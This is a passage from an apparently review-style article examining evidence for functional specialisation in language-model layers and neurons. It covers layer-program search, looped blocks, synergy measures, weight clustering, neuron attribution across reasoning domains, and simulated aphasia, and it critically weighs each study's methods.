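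The middle layers may do different work even if they share a format. Two people in an office can read and edit the same document, although one checks the figures and the other corrects the spelling. Swapping the order in which they work would often do little harm, and having either of them go over the document again might improve it. To detect a division of labour, researchers have to find cases where the order or the choice of layers makes a difference.

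### A different program for each question

Ziyue Li, Yang Li and Tianyi Zhou (2026) looked for such cases with a system called program-of-layers, or PoLar. It treats the layers of a trained model as a library of functions. A program divides them into short blocks, each of which the model skips, runs once or repeats. In a seven-layer model numbered from 0, for example, a program that repeats layers 2 and 3 and skips layer 5 runs the layers in this order:

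0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 6

PoLar has two parts. A search tries many programs on each question and checks each answer against the correct one. A small network called a router is then trained on the successful programs to choose a program for a new question without being given the answer.

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated this work on six models, using 2,000 mathematics questions at each of five levels of difficulty. They confirmed that combining skips and repeats solved more questions than either alone. The results for Qwen3-8B show how much the search found:

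| Percentage of questions solved | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the ordinary order | 48.2 | 9.4 |
| Any of five random answers from the ordinary model | 54.0 | 13.0 |
| Any of the router's five best programs | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Any program found by the search | 88.5 | 46.7 |

The last row overstates what the layers can do. The search gets many attempts and uses the correct answer to recognise success, so some of its programs may be right by luck. In a fairer comparison, with five attempts for each method, a fixed set of programs solved 43% of questions and random answers from the ordinary model solved 37%, averaged over all models and levels. Changing the order of the layers seems to help, but far less than the full search suggests.

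The successful programs were also fragile. Westerhoff and colleagues took programs that corrected a wrong answer by changing at least two blocks, and restored the changed blocks one at a time. The answer became wrong again in 44.5–66.8% of cases, depending on the model. In five of the six models, this happened no more often for difficult questions than for easy ones.

This fragility could mean that the changed blocks work together, as layers A and B do in the square-root example. It could also mean that each program changes the model's processing slightly in a way that happens to lead to the right answer, while a slightly different change does not. Several results support the second explanation. Wrong answers close to the correct one were about 1.5 times as easy to rescue as unrelated ones. On multiple-choice questions, programs that rescued Qwen3-8B tended to make it favour the letter of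 the correct option. When the researchers moved the same options to different letters, these programs did worse than the unmodified model.

### A router that repaired the format

The original study reported that its router improved accuracy by choosing suitable programs. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the router's programs helped by correcting the form of the models' answers. When they used the original search and instructions, the router helped only Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, which often failed to give their answers in the required form. A single program applied to every question corrected the form even better, so the benefit did not depend on matching a program to a question.

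In tests that used the researchers' own search and instructions that already ensured the right format, the router's first choice was the ordinary order of layers for every model and level, even though only 2–7% of its training examples were programs that left the order unchanged. This can happen if the router predicts the most common treatment of each layer. For example, if three successful programs skip layer 3, layer 8 and layer 12 respectively, each of these layers stays in place in two of the three programs. The router will therefore keep all three layers, although each successful program skips one.

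Even a real gain in accuracy can come from the way a test works. A fixed program raised Qwen3-32B's score on the fourth level from 16.6% to 33.5%, but the test cut off answers after 50 tokens, and the changed model reached its answer sooner. But Westerhoff and colleagues could not explain every result of the original study. They never matched the accuracy it reported for the router on LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which had no trouble with the format.

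They nevertheless see a possible parallel with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes information between areas of the cerebral cortex. They compare the layers to cortical areas and the router to the thalamus, which helps determine which areas take part in a task. They also point out that the cortex repeats a similar arrangement of cells throughout, much as a transformer repeats one layer design.

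The parallel with the brain fails mainly because the router did not learn to make a useful choice for each question. A program is also fixed before the model starts to answer, and its layers run one after another, whereas cortical areas work at the same time and exchange signals in both directions. Westerhoff and colleagues accept that a working counterpart of the thalamus "remains to be found". Engineers might build such a system, but the comparison gives no reason to think that ordinary training has already produced one.

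### Looping a block after retraining

The clearest difference between repeating a whole block and repeating its parts appears in models that researchers retrained to use the repetition. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Most of the paper's detailed tests used Von, which has 28 layers and 395 million parameters. In Von, each word of a story can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, unlike in the models that write text.

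They sent the residual stream through the middle nine layers up to four times. With K passes, each pass changes the stream by this rule:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (1/K) × (G(h_k) − h_k)

Here h_k is the stream before a pass, and G(h_k) is the nine layers' normal output for that stream. With four passes, each pass moves the stream a quarter of the way from h_k to G(h_k), and the next pass recalculates G from the new position. With one pass, the stream moves all the way to G(h_k), as in the original model.

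The main test used short stories about the positions of objects. The model had to combine several statements, such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C", to work out where one object was relative to another. Training stories had at most five statements, and the harder test stories had six to ten. A version of Von trained for a single pass scored 70.6% on the harder stories. Running its middle block four times without further training gave 70.7%. A version trained with the loop scored 85.7%.

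Berghaus and colleagues then divided the nine layers into smaller loops. A loop over the whole block runs layers 9 to 17 in order and returns to layer 9. If each layer has its own loop, the model runs layer 9 four times, then layer 10 four times, and so on. All versions in the table perform the same number of layer operations. The table shows each version's gain over one pass through the same model.

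| How the nine layers loop | Gain on longer stories, in points |
|---|---|
| One block of nine | 8.7 |
| Blocks of four and five | 7.9 |
| Three blocks of three | 5.9 |
| Four blocks of two and a single layer | 4.0 |
| Each layer separately | 1.5 |

Similarly, in the square-root example, running A and B alternately gives 1.417, while running A twice and then B twice gives 1.750, because A never receives B's result. Berghaus and colleagues likewise attribute the large loop's advantage to later layers feeding their results back to earlier ones. If every layer made the same kind of improvement to a shared estimate, the grouping should have mattered much less.

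The result is evidence that layers can divide a computation between them, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes them do so. Without loop training, the extra passes didn't help, so the retraining may have created this division. The block was also just the middle third of the model, chosen without searching for natural boundaries. The gain fell gradually as the block was divided, with no sudden drop to suggest that a unit had been split.

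The effect was weaker in models closer to ordinary language models. Three Qwen3 models, which process each word using only that word and earlier ones, gained 2.5–10 points on the longer stories, compared with 10–15 for Von and two similar models. Reusing the same weights was not essential. When Berghaus and colleagues gave each of Von's extra passes its own trained copy of the block, the model scored 84.3%, but had nearly twice as many parameters.

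### Synergy and redundancy

Other researchers look for organisation in the information that different parts of a model carry together. They use synergy, which is information available only from several sources jointly. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), where Y is 1 if two fair coins, X1 and X2, land differently and 0 if they match. You can work out Y only by seeing both coins, because one alone leaves the chances at 50–50. All the information about Y is therefore synergistic.

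The opposite of synergy in this sense is redundancy, which is information that each source provides by itself. This differs from redundancy under ablation, because two heads may carry the same information even if the model stops working when either is removed.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, set out the usual method of separating the two. It starts from mutual information, written I(Y; X), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

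I(Y; X1, X2) = redundancy + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergy

I(Y; X1) = redundancy + unique to X1

I(Y; X2) = redundancy + unique to X2

Researchers can calculate the left-hand sides of the three equations from data, but the equations contain four unknowns, so solving them requires an extra rule. Zhang and colleagues set redundancy equal to the smaller of I(Y; X1) and I(Y; X2). The table gives the results, in bits, for four ways of determining Y. The unique information is zero in each case.

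| What Y is | I(Y; X1) | I(Y; X2) | I(Y; X1, X2) | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A copy of one coin, with X2 always equal to X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The number of heads on two coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A list of both coins' results | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rule gives sensible answers in the first two rows. In the last row, each coin contributes only its own result, so the natural answer is two bits of unique information and no redundancy or synergy. The rule instead gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. A different rule could give zero for both without any change in the system.

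### The proposed synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues reported in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026) that language models have a synergistic core in their middle layers. They took the idea from brain research by Luppi and colleagues, who had found high synergy in networks involved in complex thought and high redundancy in areas that handle sensation and movement.

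Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemma, Llama and Qwen models prompts from six categories of task and let them write 100 tokens in reply. At each token, they recorded the size of every attention head's output. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they recorded the outputs of the experts, the alternative MLPs within a layer. They analysed every pair of heads or experts with an extended method that follows information from one token to the next. The method distinguishes four kinds of information at each of two moments, which gives 16 combinations. They used two of these, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy.

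For each head, they averaged the results over all the pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads for synergy and for redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and early and late layers as the most redundant. Ranks show only order, so some heads will rank highest even if a model has little synergy. But the ranking method does not by itself produce this arrangement across layers, since in Pythia-1B the arrangement was absent at the earliest stages of training and developed gradually.

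Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the synergistic heads matter:

- Switching heads off in order of synergy changed the output of four models more than switching them off in random order.
- Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads. Disturbing the most redundant heads did the least harm.
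- When they trained half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, choosing the most synergistic half gave better results than choosing a random half or the most redundant half. With ordinary training on worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference.

These interventions show that the ranking picks out important heads, at least for the tasks the researchers used. But synergy varies with depth in these models, so the interventions don't show that synergy makes those heads important. The random heads came from the whole model, so the comparison was partly between middle layers and all layers.

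The noise test seems to conflict with studies that found the first layer crucial and the middle layers robust. This may be because the researchers disturbed different parts of the model. Removing a whole layer also removes its MLP, whereas adding noise to attention heads leaves the MLPs intact. When Men and colleagues removed the last layer of Llama 2-7B, the loss of the MLP caused nearly all the damage. A head can therefore belong to the "redundant" group even though the model depends heavily on its layer.

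The researchers also built two networks of heads, using each pair's synergy value as a link in one and its redundancy value as a link in the other. The synergy network had short paths between heads, while the redundancy network had more distinct clusters. In these models, high synergy went with widespread connections between heads, so it is not evidence of separate parts in Simon's sense.

### How far the estimates depend on the method

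Apart from the rule for redundancy, two choices limit what the measurements can show. One is to record only the size of each head's output. The outputs (3, 4) and (−5, 0) both have size 5, but they point in different directions and would affect later layers differently. A head's output could change direction completely from one token to the next without changing the measurement.

The other is analysing heads two at a time. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which supports the idea of a synergistic core, accepts that analysing all the heads together is intractable. Pairs can miss synergy in larger groups. Suppose we toss three fair coins and let Y record whether the number of tails is odd. Y can be worked out from all three coins but is independent of any two, so a search through pairs would find no synergy.

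The March 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues provides little independent confirmation, because it uses the same kind of measurement as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, and parts of the two abstracts are almost identical. It places the core of Qwen3-8B-Base at layers 11–23. Westerhoff and colleagues found boundaries at layers 6 and 25 in Qwen3-8B, so both methods show a distinct middle, but they place its start at different layers.

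The first version of the preprint makes much stronger claims than its measurements support. Its subtitle is "A Brain-Like Intelligence Economy", and it calls the synergistic components "the physical entity of abstract reasoning". A later version has a different title and framing. The first version also describes a "physical phase transition" as tasks become harder. Its evidence is that heads formed two groups on a difficult set of questions but were mixed on an easy one. Two levels of difficulty are too few to show that the change was abrupt. Its claim that skipping early layers has minimal impact conflicts with the many experiments in which removing the first layer was catastrophic.

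Even accurate estimates would not settle what the middle layers are doing. In the table of coins, the number of heads has as much synergy as XOR, although it involves only addition. The middle layers might share a format and make many small corrections to one estimate. The activity of later attention heads may then depend on sums of earlier contributions to the residual stream, and the analysis could find synergy even if no attention head combines ideas into a new one.

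Comparing heads within the same layer would help to separate these explanations. If removing a layer's most synergistic heads harmed reasoning more than removing the same number of its other heads, depth could not explain the difference. If both did equal harm, the term "synergistic core" would mainly describe the model's middle layers.

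## Selective damage and separate abilities

Adding noise to the most synergistic heads lowered accuracy in mathematics, but those heads may matter just as much for other tasks. To show that a model has separate parts for separate abilities, researchers need a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage harms one ability but spares another, and a different kind does the reverse.

### Why the reverse result matters

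If damage impairs a model's performance on task 1 but not task 2, task 1 may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one shared resource of 100 units, and task 1 needs 80 while task 2 needs 50. Removing 30 units leaves 70, so the model fails at task 1 but still succeeds at task 2. No amount of damage to this resource could make the model fail at task 2 but succeed at task 1. If researchers find other damage that does that, a single shared resource can't explain both results. An uneven importance profile doesn't rule out the shared-resource explanation.

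A double dissociation doesn't show that each part works on only one task. Suppose two parts contribute to both tasks, and a task succeeds if their contributions to it add up to at least 5.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part A supplies | 6 | 4 |
| Part B supplies | 4 | 6 |
| Without part A | 4, fails | 6, succeeds |
| Without part B | 6, succeeds | 4, fails |

The dissociation looks perfect, even though each part does at least 40% of the work on both tasks. Even if only one of the tested tasks needs a part, that part may carry out a general operation, as the transistors in the microprocessor study did.

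### Clusters in the weights

Researchers can also look for separate parts without damaging a network, by checking whether its weights form groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define clusterability as how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They treat the network as a set of neurons joined by links, and the strength of a link is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. The measure is the normalised cut:

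normalised cut = Σ (link strength leaving group i / total link strength of the neurons in group i)

A group's total counts each link inside the group twice, once for each neuron it connects. In Simon's building, each room has one link of 100 between its two cubicles and two links of 1 to the other room, so its total is 202, of which 2 leaves the room. The normalised cut is 2/202 + 2/202, or about 0.02. If we instead grouped each cubicle with its counterpart in the other room, the normalised cut would be 200/202 + 200/202, or about 1.98. A low value means the groups are well separated. Dividing the value by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that crosses its boundary.

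As a null model, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network and searched for groups again, to test whether the original was more clustered than the shuffled copies. They trained small networks to classify images of handwritten digits or clothes, then pruned 90% of the weights, because a penalty on connections may be one reason modules evolve. The table shows the results for ten groups and ten networks of each kind. Training with dropout made the networks more clustered.

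| Images | Dropout | Strength crossing boundaries, trained | Strength crossing boundaries, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Digits | Yes | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothes | No | 70% | 73% | 9 of 10 |
| Clothes | Yes | 65% | 73% | 10 of 10 |

The trained networks are reliably more clustered than the shuffled ones, but they are still fairly monolithic. About two-thirds of their link strength crosses group boundaries, compared with 1% in Simon's building.

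Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained. Each was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. But when the researchers divided the small networks into only two groups, none was significantly more clustered than its shuffled copies. A medium-sized image network usually passed the test only after training with dropout and pruning. Penalties on the size of the weights had irregular effects and sometimes left networks remarkably unclustered, which is relevant to language models because weight decay is a similar penalty.

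Another experiment tested whether a task with separate parts produces clusters. In one set of images, two different digits appeared side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained on the matching digits, but not in absolute terms. This gives limited support to the idea that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently.

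Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Applying the normalised cut to a transformer is harder, because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Rotating the stream changes the individual weights but not the model's answers, so the normalised cut could differ between two versions of a model that give the same answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on language models in which researchers usually start from a task instead, such as arithmetic or recalling a fact, and look for the neurons it depends on.

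### Finding the neurons behind a task

Han and colleagues extended this approach to 46 tasks in four domains. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

- Language (8 tasks): for example, continuing "The keys on the table" with "are" instead of "is".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks): arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks): for example, whether an object floats or sinks.
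- Social reasoning (9 tasks): for example, how somebody feels after winning a competition.

Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". To find the neurons responsible for the difference, the researchers used attribution patching, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer.
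2. Do the same for the alternative input.
3. Calculate the slope for each neuron, which is how fast the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one rises as the neuron's activation rises.
4. Multiply the difference in activation by the slope, and add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

score = (original activation − alternative activation) × slope

A neuron needs both a difference in activation and an effect on the answer to score highly. These invented figures show why:

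| What the neuron does | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects plurals and affects the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Detects plurals only | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The direct method, called activation patching, would replace one neuron's activation with its alternative value, finish running the model, and repeat this for every other neuron. The smallest model in the study has 1.3 million MLP neurons, so this would take 1.3 million runs for each pair. Attribution patching scores all the neurons together, but it assumes the slope stays the same between the two activations. The estimate can be wrong if the change pushes a later neuron past a threshold.

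The researchers applied the method to six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, which was 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They used only pairs on which the model got both answers right, and left a task out for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of the task's pairs.

### Separate neurons in the same layers

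Han and colleagues compared the neurons for every two tasks using the Jaccard index:

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons. So even tasks in the same domain use mostly different neurons, but tasks in different domains still share far more than expected by chance.

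The researchers then ablated the neurons selected for one task while running the model on another. They replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the alternative version of the second task. Across all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

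| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

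Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because the difference between its last two figures was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two-thirds of the combinations within a domain. If each domain had equal weight, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three.

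The most important finding for the study of layers is that the neurons for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, while language neurons were also common in early layers. **Removing a whole layer would remove neurons for arithmetic, physical reasoning and social reasoning together, so ablating layers would not show that these neurons are separate.** A model can therefore have nearly the same importance profile on several kinds of reasoning and still use largely different neurons for each.

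The separation is clearest among the few neurons with the highest scores. When the researchers selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and about 16.6 across domains. These models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons among many more that serve several domains.

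### What the ablations measure

The size of the losses depends strongly on the replacement. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared the alternative activations with averages and zeros. Each cell gives the loss within the domain, then the loss on other domains, in percentage points.

| Domain | Alternative activations | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
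| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods harm the neurons' own domain more, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the replacement itself. However, substituting alternative activations also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while substituting averages mostly removes information. With averages, the model lost less than two points on physical reasoning. These neurons carry information about the answer, but the model doesn't depend heavily on them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

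### Shared templates and assumed domains

Tasks in one domain may use the same neurons because their prompts look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples, followed by a new case and the word "Answer:". The model chooses between labels such as "floats" and "sinks", and the researchers measured its neurons just before it chose. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help the model pick a label from the examples, whatever the question is about. Three of the social tasks also have two solved examples, which might help explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains.

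Neurons can also be selected for an unintended reason because of how the pairs are written. Two physical tasks reverse the question, for example by asking which object is "harder" instead of "easier" to stack, and several logic tasks change "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". The high-scoring neurons in these tasks could track this reversal more than the reasoning about objects or logic.

Han and colleagues addressed part of this problem by measuring how similar the prompts were. They sorted the tasks into four groups by shared neurons and compared these groups with the four domains, using an index on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of similarity in wording or meaning scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity predicted, but the estimated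 effect of domain was about a third as large with the best of these measures as with the others. A stronger check would put tasks from all four domains into the same templates, and tasks from one domain into several different ones.

GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, served as a baseline. It got both versions right on 77% of the language pairs but on only 3–9% of the reasoning pairs. Random choices would succeed on 25%, but GPT-2 scored lower on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the texts alone don't produce the full pattern.

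However, GPT-2 is a poor comparison for the larger models because it differs from them in size and training as well as in reasoning ability. The slopes may also mean little when changing the question barely affects a model. Repeating the analysis on checkpoints of one large model, saved before and after it learned to reason, would be fairer.

The domain labels are assumptions too. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains using general knowledge of the brain networks, and they note that researchers have not tested many of the tasks in people. If some labels were wrong, the study would still show that these groups of tasks use different neurons, but it would be weaker evidence of a resemblance to the brain.

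### The argument from convergence

Han and colleagues argue that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests it is a good solution to a problem both faced. Similarly, if evolution and gradient descent both separate language from several kinds of reasoning, the separation may come from the problems brains and models have to solve.

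One theory is that brains are specialised because active neurons use a lot of energy, and using only a few for each task saves it. Training a language model does not penalise the number of active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without this pressure. They suggest that separate neurons instead keep abilities from interfering with one another. A model processing a detective story has to track the grammar, the motives and the path of a bullet, and if the same neurons handled all three, the signals could corrupt one another. During training, an update that improved arithmetic could also damage social reasoning if they shared neurons.

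This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Researchers could test it by training models on mixtures of text that create more or less interference and seeing whether the separation changes.

The comparison with echolocation is also weaker than it seems, because bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote. Human writing separates topics and ways of reasoning, so a model could pick up these divisions from its data. Nor are the six models independent cases, since they have similar designs and training text.

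The study also looked for groups that neuroscientists had already proposed. It didn't test whether the model separates other kinds of text just as well, such as recipes and contracts, for which nobody has proposed separate brain networks. If the model does, the findings would support specialisation in general more than a brain-like division of abilities. The results are evidence that location matters to function, but much weaker evidence that any intelligent system must be modular.

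### Less tidy divisions

Earlier studies found a less complete division. According to Han and colleagues' summary, *The LLM language network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used a localiser to look for language-selective units. A localiser is a method from brain research that finds the areas that respond more strongly in one condition than in another. For language, it typically compares real language with nonsense words. The model needed the selected units for language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

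The choice of method may explain part of the difference. A localiser selects units that respond differently, whether or not the response affects the answer, while attribution patching also takes the effect on the answer into account. The localiser might therefore have missed reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found. Alternatively, the neurons found with the detailed pairs might be tied to particular kinds of question and not to reasoning in general.

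Hanna and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits for tasks about the form of language, such as grammar and word meanings, with the circuits for tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. They found some separation between the two groups. Han and colleagues object that combining all reasoning and knowledge tasks in one group could hide divisions among them.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports more entanglement, but within language itself. The researchers imitated Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They also trained it to recognise garbled computer output, so that they would not mistake an ordinary model failure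 for aphasia.

They then switched off attention heads one at a time and ranked them by the classifier's score for how aphasic the model's story was. Next, they switched off heads cumulatively from the top of the ranking until the classifier gave the target condition a probability above 50%, and restored any heads that weren't needed. This worked in 54 of 66 cases, across 11 models, two stories and three targets (the third was aphasia of any type). In Llama-2-13B, for example, they had to switch off 101 heads to produce Broca-like speech.

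The sets of heads for the two conditions overlapped substantially. For the same model and story, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and overall they shared about three times as many heads as expected by chance. A head that made speech more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like as well. The damage also affected answers to general knowledge and history questions, where the probability of correct answers typically fell to about 41% of its original value.

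The damaged models also failed to keep their type of aphasia on prompts that the search had not used. Only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type, although the models' language was generally worse. The search seems to have found heads that, when damaged, made one particular story look like the intended aphasia, rather than heads responsible for grammar or meaning. This makes it hard to accept the study's claim to have isolated language functions in discrete circuits.

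Adding a direction to the residual stream worked better on new prompts. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the average residual stream for healthy speakers' transcripts from the average for patients' transcripts, then added the difference while an intact model generated answers. Two experts labelled the answers, and the table includes an answer under a label if either expert gave it that label.

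| Direction added | Broca-like answers | Wernicke-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

Each direction mainly produces its own type, even though the two directions are very similar, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90. But the directions could be making the model imitate the style of the transcripts, so this result is not evidence of damage to separate abilities.

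The aphasia study is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, since both kinds of aphasia affect language and they also found neurons shared among language tasks. One study damaged attention heads and the other MLP neurons, and the sets of heads may have been large enough to harm several abilities. Researchers disagree about whether damaged models resemble patients at all. According to the aphasia study, one earlier team reproduced individual patients' picture-naming errors by damaging layers, while another concluded that the errors of damaged language models do not resemble human aphasia.

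### Modules hidden by the choice of units

Even if every unit takes part in two abilities, the abilities may still be separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity, according to how much a researcher has to transform the network's activity to separate two functions. Suppose two units must store a number p for task P and a number q for task Q:

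| Level | Permitted change | What the two units might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reordering the units | p and q |
| Orthogonal | Rotating the activity | p + q and p − q |
| Linear | Also stretching and slanting it, within a limit | p + q and q |

In the second row, let p be 3 and q be 1, so the units hold 4 and 2. Zeroing either unit spoils both numbers. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one coordinate depends only on p and the other only on q, so a researcher can remove either number and keep the other. In the third row, no rotation separates the numbers completely, but the second unit holds q, and subtracting it from the first gives p. In a real network, each function would occupy a subspace with many dimensions, and a third subspace would hold everything else.

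Saha and colleagues measured separation with a double dissociation index. Selective loss is the drop in accuracy on the task an ablation should harm, and collateral loss is the drop on the task it should spare.

index = smaller selective loss − larger collateral loss

If the result is negative, the index is 0. The researchers illustrate this with small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. After learning a linear transformation, they ran the networks with one subspace removed at every step:

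| | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Without the motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Without the colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Without the remaining dimensions | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Choosing single units or using a rotation gave an index near zero. The last row shows that the two tasks also share information outside their own subspaces.

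The main comparison used networks trained on 11 tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used a function called softplus, whose output is never negative, so a unit can be almost inactive during one task. Others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. Earlier researchers had found clear groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

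| Transformation | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| None: units chosen by how much they varied in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better set of units in the tanh network raised the index to only 0.08. The network had separable functions, but its separate parts were mixtures of units. An ablation study of single units would therefore have wrongly concluded that the network had no modules. (In the softplus network, the linear transformation should have done at least as well as the rotation, since every rotation is also a linear transformation. The small drop suggests that the search did not find the best one.)

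### Whether a rotation can create the separation

A flexible enough learned transformation might produce a separation that the network doesn't have. A rotation only changes the coordinates, but a general linear transformation can also stretch some directions far more than others, which magnifies tiny differences. In tests on an image network, some learned transformations stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

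For the recurrent networks, the evidence against this worry is good. Saha and colleagues replaced the learned transformation in the motion and colour networks with random ones that stretched the activity by the same amounts, and the average index fell from 0.261 to 0.0009. It was 0.010 when they learned new transformations from shuffled answers. The method also did not separate tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. Most importantly, they measured losses in the running network, so a convenient choice of coordinates could not by itself produce a selective effect.

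The evidence for language models is different, because it comes chiefly from retrieval. Saha and colleagues studied Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL. They trained transformations to put sentences with the same meaning close together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical structure close together in another. They then checked whether each subspace could find the right kind of match for a new sentence. The score compares the two subspaces:

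score = (accuracy of the intended subspace − accuracy of the other) / accuracy of the intended subspace

Each cell gives the score for grammar, followed by the score for meaning, when the researchers counted only the closest match.

| Model | Reordering dimensions | Rotation | General linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
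| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

These scores show that a linear transformation can largely separate the information about grammar and meaning in the residual stream, but not that the model uses the two separately. In the recurrent networks, for example, Saha and colleagues could predict the strength of the motion signal well from a single direction, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

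The low scores for reordering are also weak evidence about neurons. The researchers analysed dimensions of the residual stream, whose coordinates may be arbitrary, whereas Han and colleagues found their separation among MLP neurons. The two teams also divided abilities differently, since Han and colleagues put grammar and word meanings in the same domain.

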